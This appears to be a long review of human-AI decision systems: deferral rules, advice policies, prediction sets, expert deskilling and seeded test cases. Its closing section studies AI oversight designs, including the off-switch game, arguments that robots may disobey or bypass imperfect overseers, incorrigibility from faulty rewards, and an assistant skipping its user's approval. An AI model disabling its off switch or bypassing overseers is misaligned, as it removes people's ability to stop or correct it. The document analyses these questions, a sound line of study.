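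The fully automated row was computed from the AI's scores, without participants. Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points over letting people decide every case with the score shown. With those cases automated, showing the score on the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The curve is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so a case's exact score in that range hardly helps anyone. Even a statistical model that combined each participant's answer with the AI's score reached only 75.3%.

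The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points for every policy. They were also more accurate than the usual method, which measures people's accuracy without AI and assumes it stays fixed. For the lowest and highest of the three scores, that method predicts 61% and 74%. The curve predicted 73% and 79%, and participants' actual accuracy was 73% and 78%. The largest error was for people who saw no score. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are slightly easier for people too.

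The August 2026 version adds calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web access. Sol would be 86.4% accurate alone and 86.7% under the best policy, which would have people decide 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's score, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. Giving people the final say on every case would therefore lose more accuracy with Sol than with GPT-4o. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024, which nobody has tested. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

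### Advising only when it is likely to help

If a person has to decide every case, the system can still choose when to offer advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained such a policy on 6,250 human predictions about whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. The person first makes a prediction. The policy considers that prediction, an algorithm's risk score and the defendant's record, and shows the score only if it is likely to be more accurate than the person's prediction. The person may then revise their answer.

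They tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 defendants. Accuracy is one minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect.

| Advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always, after a first answer | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy recommends it | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm really is closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. With the learned policy, people came close to that score but did not beat it, though they did beat the algorithm on a simpler measure, the average size of the error. The policy in the last row uses the true outcomes to decide when to advise, so its result is the best that a better policy could achieve.

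People who saw advice on every case adopted it exactly in 31% of the cases where it differed from their own answer. With the learned policy, which advised on 37% of cases, they adopted it 74% of the time. With advice at random times, they adopted it 68% of the time, so most of the difference probably comes from seeing advice less often and not from the policy's choice of cases. Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm, which never predicted a risk of zero. They almost stopped predicting zero themselves, although it had been one of their more accurate answers.

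The accuracy scores don't show that the learned policy changed the kind of errors people made. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as high, people with the learned policy wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% for people who always got advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. A court that cares most about missed risks might prefer constant advice. The participants weren't judges, and Noti and Chen say their results may not carry over to professionals. The method also saves no labour, since the person has to answer every case before the policy can act.

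### Letting the person choose from a shorter list

Another approach limits which answers the person can give. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, build the list with conformal prediction:

1. Take some cases with known answers and record how much probability the classifier gave to each right answer.
2. Choose a cutoff so that a set share of those probabilities, say 95%, lie above it.
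3. For a new case, list every answer whose probability is above the cutoff.
4. Require the person to pick from the list.

The right answer is on the list about 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the person is bound to be wrong because they must choose from the list. A lower cutoff makes this rarer but leaves longer lists, which are harder to choose from. The best cutoff depends on how people choose, so one algorithm finds it by trying different cutoffs on real people.

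In a test of the idea, 2,751 people sorted photographs into 16 categories. The classifier was 84.8% accurate, and people working alone were 76.0% accurate. In a lenient version of the system, participants could also pick "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on the system's list. They did worse with this version than with the strict one, which limited them to the list, at every competitive cutoff. Like the people in the fact-checking experiment, they seem to have been poor judges of when to depart from the machine.

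When a question has only two possible answers, such as "fraud" or "legitimate", a list contains either one or both. The classifier decides the cases where the list has one answer and the person decides the rest, so the method becomes selective automation.

Forcing the choice can hurt people whom the expert would have served correctly. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show that reducing it lowers accuracy. In the worked example, letting the classifier's answers stand on the clear cases gives 16 more correct answers a day than the expert would. If the classifier's and the expert's errors are independent, 39 people a day get a right answer only because of the classifier, and 23 get a wrong one only because of it. The paper's method caps how often such harm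 happens, using only records of people deciding alone. It relies on an assumption that no data can confirm, roughly that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a series of linked decisions. In its game, 1,600 participants chose which burning tile to treat next as a wildfire spread. An AI scored every option, and the system allowed only those within a chosen distance of the best score. That distance can range from zero, which leaves the person almost no choice, to a maximum that allows every option. At the best setting, participants did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI. A 2% lead in a game is small, but few of the systems covered here beat the AI while leaving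 a person to choose.

### When a person has to decide whatever the accuracy

A law or professional rule may require a particular person to make a decision. In the United States, for example, judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and the risk score is only advice. Vaccaro and colleagues mention "legal, ethical, or safety reasons" for ruling out full automation. When it is ruled out, it makes sense to compare AI-assisted people with people working alone, and AI assistance did well in that comparison.

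Accountability can require that a person decide even when no law does. Someone who is refused a loan may want a named person to explain the refusal and, if necessary, reverse it. An average gain of 16 right answers is little comfort to one of the 23 people whom the expert would have judged correctly. A person should also decide when the recorded outcome misses part of what matters, as the risk score did at the hotline. Regulations there also required allegations of bodily injury or sexual abuse to be investigated, whatever the worker or the tool concluded.

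A team with such a duty can still choose what the reviewer sees. In the fact-checking experiment, showing a score raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 72%, and showing one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact number. The team should also work out what it would lose by having a person review every case. In the worked example, it would lose 15 correct answers a day plus the time to review 800 more cases, and an organisation may reasonably accept that. Its reviewers need the conditions that the hotline workers had, including access to the original records and a practical way to disagree. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's answer has no basis for overriding it, so requiring their approval adds work without providing a check.

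## Keeping the expert attentive and skilled over months of use

A reviewer who has the records and the authority to disagree can still get worse at catching the model's errors over time. After months of seeing mostly correct answers, they may become complacent, checking less because they expect the machine to be right. An expert who gets fewer cases may also lose skill. Either way, the expert's accuracy depends partly on the deferral rule, while the ideal rule treats $P(m=y\mid x)$ as a fixed property of the expert.

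### How a rule can wear down its own expert

The deferral rule decides how many cases the expert sees, and practice on those cases affects the expert's accuracy. The team measures that accuracy and retrains the rule, which again changes the cases the expert sees.

Suppose that in the worked example the expert's accuracy on unclear cases depends on practice. With no unclear cases it settles at 60%, and it rises in a straight line to 85% at 200 cases a day. At $n$ cases a day it is

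$$a(n)=0.60+0.25\times\frac{n}{200}.$$

At 80 cases a day, the expert is right 70% of the time, the same as the classifier. While the rule sends all 200 cases to the expert, the expert stays at 85% and every retraining produces the same rule.

Suppose that a staff shortage limits the expert to 60 unclear cases a day for several months, and the expert's accuracy falls to 67.5%. When the shortage ends, the team retrains the rule on recent data, in which the classifier is more accurate than the expert. The ideal rule would stop deferring at once. A cautious team might instead send the expert 20 fewer cases a day after each retraining, and wait for the expert's accuracy to settle before retraining again.

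| Unclear cases routed a day | Expert right | System right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (before the shortage) | 85% | 946 |
| 60 | 67.5% | 914.5 |
| 40 | 65% | 914 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 914.5 |
| 0 | 60% | 916 |

The team expects the first cut to gain half a correct answer a day, because the classifier is 2.5 points better on the 20 cases it takes over. Instead, the system loses half a correct answer a day, because the expert gets worse on the other 40. After that, each cut raises system accuracy slightly, so deferring less seems right from the team's records. The system ends up giving 30 fewer correct answers a day than it did at the start.

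This loop has fixed points, where retraining leaves the number of routed cases unchanged, at 0 and 200 cases a day. The tipping point between them is 80 cases a day.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this loop. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces. In the example, routing no cases is stable but far from optimal.

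Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point close to the optimum if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. This guarantee doesn't cover the invented example, because its loss counts errors and its rule either routes a case or keeps it.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who decides how much work to hand to an AI. Skill grows when the person works alone and gets feedback, and it decays when the AI does the work. If the person always hands over the same share $p$, skill settles at a single level,

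$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the decay and 1 is perfect skill. If the person hands over more whenever the AI does better, there are two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. A better AI makes the second outcome more likely, because it leads people at more starting points to delegate. The model also predicts that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first and will later do worse than they would have done without it. That prediction relies on the assumption that a person working alone eventually becomes perfect, which few experts do.

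*The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds the same two outcomes in a similar model and describes the dependent one as irreversible. This follows from its equations, in which a person with no capability left cannot learn. Both models show how a trap could form, but neither is evidence that experts are in one.

If experts see the classifier's predictions and their answers then become its next training labels, each new model learns to copy people whom the previous model influenced. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) shows that such a system improves with each round if people improve on the model's answers and gets worse if they make them worse. A team that scores the model only against human answers can't tell whether the system is improving or getting worse.

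Sühr and colleagues tested how people respond to model advice with 1,408 participants, who each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The best solution to each puzzle can be computed, so the researchers knew the correct answers. People improved on the advice at many levels of model quality, although they sometimes submitted solutions worse than the one they were shown. The researchers estimate that repeatedly retraining the model on participants' answers would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. This is an extrapolation, since they did not retrain a model this way and test it on people again.

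### Less effort alongside a better machine

Complacency can begin within a single session. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent less time on statements when the AI was confident. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains such behaviour with a model in which a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a job candidate. The recruiter can either follow the signal or make an effort to find out the right answer. This effort, $C$, is measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. The recruiter checks only if the chance that the AI's advice is wrong exceeds $C$.

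Suppose half the candidates are suitable and $C$ is 0.2. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, the recruiter checks most candidates and the final decision is right in 98.6% of cases. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks fewer candidates and the final decision is right in only 96% of cases. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the figure is 98.8%. The middle AI gives the worst result of the three because it is accurate enough to discourage checking but still makes many mistakes. The model exaggerates this effect by assuming that checking always finds the right answer.

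In the worked example, the classifier gets 3% of the clear cases wrong, so checking one is worthwhile to a reviewer only if they value the effort at less than 3% of what a right answer is worth to them. A reviewer who stops checking these cases is responding sensibly to their incentives, so reminders to be careful probably won't help much.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged candidates' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had measured that ability. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI, an AI they knew to be about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or one that was almost always right. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

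| Recruiters' AI | Decisions right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent more time than those with the 85% AI, but the evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

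Popular accounts have overstated the result. In an excerpt from the book *Co-Intelligence* on Big Think, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but the table shows that they did slightly better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the popular account also misses the main lesson. The 85% AI alone would have beaten every group of recruiters who used an imperfect AI, so Collins would take people out of this task. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One was said to perform "very well" and make "a few" mistakes, and the other to perform "well" and make "some". This wording could have caused the difference in effort. If so, describing a good classifier more cautiously would be an easy way to keep reviewers checking, though nobody has tested this.

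The recruiters saw a recommendation on every application, so the result applies mainly to people who review the classifier's answers. Experts who receive cases without a prediction have no recommendation to follow. The experiment also lasted about an hour, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of skill loss in medicine. It followed doctors at four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. After that, examinations were done with or without AI depending on their date. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. It measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom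 the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

After doctors began using AI regularly, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the AI made them less motivated and less focused when working without it. Lack of practice is a less likely explanation, since the number of examinations without AI fell by less than a fifth.

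The study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Either could help explain why the detection rate in the second period was 25.3% even with the AI on, lower than the unaided rate before. However, the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the drop in unaided detection remained after adjusting for age and sex.

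The drop was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change. The detection rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed.

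In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs controlled trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review mentioned earlier, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI exposure only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues.

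A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, matched for patient characteristics. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the installation got better at finding them without AI, while the other doctors stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that it covered a single centre, that it included no beginners and that some of its authors had developed the AI.

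In both countries the doctors did about half of their examinations without AI, so the amount of unaided work doesn't explain why the results differ. The three-month study may have caught a temporary dip that would average out over three years, or the Polish drop may have come from the change in patients. The studies give a team reason to measure its experts' unaided accuracy, but no reliable estimate of how far it will fall. Neither study involved deferral, which takes whole cases away from the expert.

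### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a case with a known answer that the team mixes into the expert's ordinary work. Airport baggage screening already uses such tests. Software adds the image of a weapon to X-rays of some real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Huang and Vishnoi similarly recommend randomly chosen probe tasks to measure what people can do unaided.

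In the worked example, the team could add five seeded unclear cases a day to the routed queue. With the same error rates as in the probes for recovery, the team needs about 42 seeded cases, or nine days, to detect a fall from 85% to 70%. Detecting a fall to 77% takes about 138 cases, or 28 days. Seeding cases is most useful when the true answers to ordinary cases arrive months late or never.

Detecting complacency requires a different kind of seeded case, because reviewers see few classifier errors. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 40 of the clear cases each day, and the classifier gets about 1.2 of them wrong. If the reviewer used to correct 42% of these errors and now corrects 20%, the team needs about 28 errors to detect the drop, which takes more than three weeks. Adding four cases a day with a deliberately wrong classifier answer cuts that to about a week. The software has to keep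 those answers from taking effect if the reviewer misses them.

Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The prevalence effect makes this plausible. The evidence is indirect, though, since Evans and colleagues used their test mammograms to count misses and did not test whether seeing them improved readers' attention.

### Unaided work and feedback

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* also wanted a required amount of work without AI, and suggested that younger doctors redo some of the AI's work themselves. These proposals are reasonable, but nobody in these studies compared groups with and without such a requirement.

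When a deferral system hides its predictions, the expert works unaided, but only on hard cases. Beginners often learn from easier ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that automation could remove the routine work through which people build expertise, and proposes assigning junior staff tasks at the edge of their current ability. In the worked example, the expert also receives a random 5% of the clear cases. These 40 cases a day give the expert practice and are used to measure their accuracy.

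Practice probably helps more if people find out whether they were right. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill grows only through feedback on independent work. Feedback also kept Mackworth's observers more alert, though it may increase the threshold shift that rare targets cause. There is less evidence that paying for accuracy helps. Sühr and colleagues offered some participants more money for better solutions and found no improvement.

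### A minimum flow of cases

The team can also set a minimum number of unclear cases for the expert each day, so that the rule doesn't reduce the expert's practice too far. In the invented case, a minimum of 100 would keep the expert at 72.5%, above the classifier. After the next retraining, the rule would send the expert more cases, and the number would climb back towards 200. A minimum of 20 would not help, because the expert would settle at 62.5%. Ten probes a day can detect an expert's recovery, but they are too few here because this expert recovers only by practising.

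A team that has stopped deferring needs to start sending cases to the expert again before measurements show that the expert is more accurate than the classifier. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of the 200 unclear cases each day, and the team sends them all to an expert whose accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 85% over 90 days. The system gets fewer cases right than the classifier alone would for the first 36 days, makes up the loss by day 72, and gets 30 more right per day by day 90. A team that retrains after 30 days would measure the expert at 68% and cancel the plan six days before the expert caught up with the classifier. To avoid the early losses, the team could keep the classifier's answers as final and use the expert's only for practice, with feedback, until the expert is reliably above 70%.

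How large a floor a real expert needs is unknown. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates the smallest share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

$$h_{\min}=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's error rate, $\varphi$ is the rate at which people learn from cases where the AI fails, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which their skill decays on cases they leave to it. If $\varphi$ is ten times $\gamma$, the human share of the work is 25% for an AI that is wrong 30% of the time and 77% for one that is wrong 3% of the time. People therefore need to do more of the work when the AI is more reliable, because they see fewer failures to learn from.

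The result depends heavily on that assumption about learning. If experts learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from catching a wrong one, the 77% drops to 16%. The formula also fits reviewers better than routed experts, who work out each case themselves and can learn from it whether or not the classifier would have failed. A team can estimate its own curve by giving similar experts different flows for a few months and comparing their scores on the same seeded cases.

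## Relying on fallible overseers in AI systems designed to defer to people

Several proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe also depend on a person staying accurate and attentive. In these designs, the AI lets a person, called the overseer, stop it, correct it or choose an action for it. Like learning to defer, these designs compare the person's chance of being right with the machine's, and they make much the same assumptions about the person. Mistakes can do more harm here, though, because an AI that underrates its overseer may carry on after the overseer has told it to stop, whereas a deferral rule that underrates its expert lets the classifier answer some cases that the expert would have answered better.

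### The off-switch game

A robot with the job of fetching coffee can't do it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Their game has three steps:

1. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's objective is to get the best outcome for the person.
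2. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait.
3. If the robot waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, because good actions go ahead and bad ones don't. Waiting is strictly better if the robot's distribution also includes both good and bad values of $U$. The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants therefore gives it a reason to keep the switch. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the person might make a mistake.

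The person's decision also has to depend on $U$. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the better of the two.

### Adding an error rate

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability $g$ and −10 otherwise, and the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. The two main options are then worth

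$$\text{act: }10g-10(1-g)=20g-10,\qquad \text{wait: }10g(1-e)-10(1-g)e=10(g-e).$$

Waiting beats acting exactly when $e<1-g$, or equivalently $1-e>g$, which means the overseer is more likely to be right than the AI. Waiting must also beat switching off, which requires $e<g$. Together, these two conditions are the ideal deferral rule, which compares the expert's probability of being right with the probability of the most probable class, here the larger of $g$ and $1-g$.

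| Overseer's error rate | Act, $g=0.6$ | Wait, $g=0.6$ | Act, $g=0.9$ | Wait, $g=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

An AI that is right 60% of the time should defer to any overseer who errs less than 40% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the overseer has to err less than 10% of the time, so a more capable AI needs a better overseer.

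In the worked example, the expert errs on 15% of the unclear cases and the classifier on 30%, so deferring to the expert reduces errors. On the 800 clear cases, the expert errs 5% of the time and the classifier 3%, so a deferral system makes fewer errors by leaving those cases to the classifier. An AI that applied the same comparison to its off switch would disable the switch for 800 of its 1,000 daily decisions.

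The limit is looser when a bad action does more harm than a good one does good. Let $G$ be the gain from a good action and $L$ the loss from a bad one. Let $c$ be the share of bad actions that the overseer stops and $s$ the share of good ones. Compared with acting, waiting gains

$$(1-g)\,c\,L-g\,s\,G,$$

which is the condition for useful human review with the stakes added. With $g=0.9$, $G=10$ and $L=50$, the AI should wait for an overseer who errs up to 36% of the time.

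Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. Their person allows the action with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. Errors are then rare when much is at stake. A person who errs on 10% of actions worth ±10 would err on about 45% of actions worth ±1. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, waiting beats the better of the other two moves by

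$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the person when it is uncertain and the person is discerning, and more reason to bypass them when it has a strong opinion and they often overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

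Their model probably overestimates real overseers. It treats serious mistakes as rare, but the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers slipped into their normal work, and they missed them because cancers were rare. *Human Control* (2023) later stated similar conditions more explicitly. It proves that a system that learns a person's preferences will obey shutdown requests if, among other things, the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. That is a false-alarm rate of zero, which no group of experts in the studies above achieved.

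### Whether to obey an imperfect person

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that always obeying an imperfect person can lead to worse results. In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot tries to infer from them what the person wants. Any one order may be a mistake, but mistakes average out over many orders, so a robot that acts on its estimate can do better than one that follows every order literally. They prove that such a robot does at least as well on average in every round if its model of the person is correct. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person makes no mistakes. The worse the person's orders, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from them, though the robot also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

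In the worked example, the system gives 16 more correct answers a day than the expert alone, and it would lose that gain if it obeyed the expert on every case.

The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did little harm. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and compares those orders with what it would have done based on its model. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually choose when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

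Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges the assumption that the AI's own estimate is sound. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the AI's reward function. A risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and a safe one is always worth 1. When the risky action is worth −50, the faulty AI scores it at +54, so it ignores the person's orders. This happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% contribute at most 1.45, so on average the AI does more harm than good even if the person gives perfect orders.

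Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no more reason to obey a shutdown order than any other order. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to shut down on request, the person can order the safe action and stop the AI if it disobeys. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. Carey favors this design because it relies on one small module that engineers can verify, whereas the off-switch game relies on the whole reward function and every prior probability being right. The hard-coded version also fails if the AI can avoid situations where the switch works.

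The same problem appears in the simpler calculation. Suppose the AI estimates $g$ at 0.9, the truth is 0.6, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, so it acts. At the true value of $g$, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4. If the AI waited, the overseer would stop 44% of its proposals, compared with 26% if the estimate of 0.9 were right. After 50 proposals, that is about 22 stops instead of 13, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The AI never collects this evidence if it acts without waiting for its overseer.

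Waiting may not correct the error either. An AI that is right 90% of the time would also have 44% of its proposals stopped if its overseer erred 42.5% of the time. If the AI starts out surer of its own judgement than of the overseer's, it will conclude from the objections that the overseer is unreliable. Telling the two explanations apart requires independent evidence of whether some of the stopped actions would have done harm.

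Milli and colleagues are right about an AI whose model is correct, but an off switch is meant for cases where the model is wrong. Suppose that, in the worked example, a fault cuts the classifier's accuracy on the clear cases to 80% while its estimated accuracy stays at 97%. The system then gets 640 + 170 = 810 cases right, 120 fewer than the expert would. Since an independent system gets 16 more cases right than the expert on a normal day, it does better on average only if undetected faults affect fewer than about 12% of days. A designer who can't show that faults are this rare should make the system obey the expert, even though it will then make 16 more errors on a normal day.

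### When the AI knows something the overseer doesn't

An overseer who reasons perfectly may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

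| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user can infer from a request that the code is new and decide correctly. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

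Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the best policy defer less often, so partial fixes can backfire. With a full report, where the assistant tells the user which code it has and waits every time, the average is (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, the highest possible. An overseer's error rate therefore depends partly on what the AI reports, just as a routed expert's accuracy depends on what is on the screen.

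### Asking a mentor for help

In other designs, the AI learns from a person it can consult, called a mentor, with proven limits on how much harm it does along the way. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to a set of possible models of the world. It considers the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them.

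Suppose three world models have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%, and the agent considers only the first two. It judges each plan by its worst case, so it prefers a plan worth 0.5 in both models to one worth 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws a world model and a mentor model at random according to their probabilities and uses them to estimate the value of the mentor's behaviour. It defers if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan, here 0.5, plus a random amount. If the estimate is 0.8 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

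Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. With enough pessimism, the agent will also very probably never be the first to cause any event in a very broad class. These results require the mentor's behaviour and the true world to be among the possibilities that the agent started with, but they don't require the mentor to be good. A bad mentor still weakens the guarantees, because the mentor may cause a disaster and the guarantee about unprecedented events doesn't stop the agent from repeating it. The agent also requires too much computation to build as described.

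Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the probabilities over worlds. In each round $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or has the mentor pick one. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through them all. With $\pi^m$ as the mentor's policy, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

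$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

They assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both fall to zero as $T$ grows.

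Low regret means only that the agent is about as safe as the mentor. A mentor who causes a catastrophe in one round in 10,000 has a $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 37%, chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds, and an agent with no regret has the same chance. For a 99% chance, the mentor could fail in only about one round in a million.

Both proofs assume the agent can reach the mentor at any step. If the mentor is away when an unfamiliar input arrives, Plaut and colleagues' agent can only guess. Cohen and Hutter's agent could still follow its cautious plan, unless the worst case of every plan is worth zero, in which case it always defers and has no alternative. Cohen and Hutter's proof can cover a mentor who changes, because it lets the mentor's behaviour depend on the whole history. Plaut and colleagues require a fixed policy that depends only on the current input, so a mentor who would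 answer the same question differently at the end of a shift doesn't fit their model. Under both guarantees, the agent asks less and less often, which is convenient for the mentor but leaves them out of practice for the rare, unfamiliar cases where the agent still needs help.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (*Article 14*, European Commission) will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, halt it with a stop button or something similar, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

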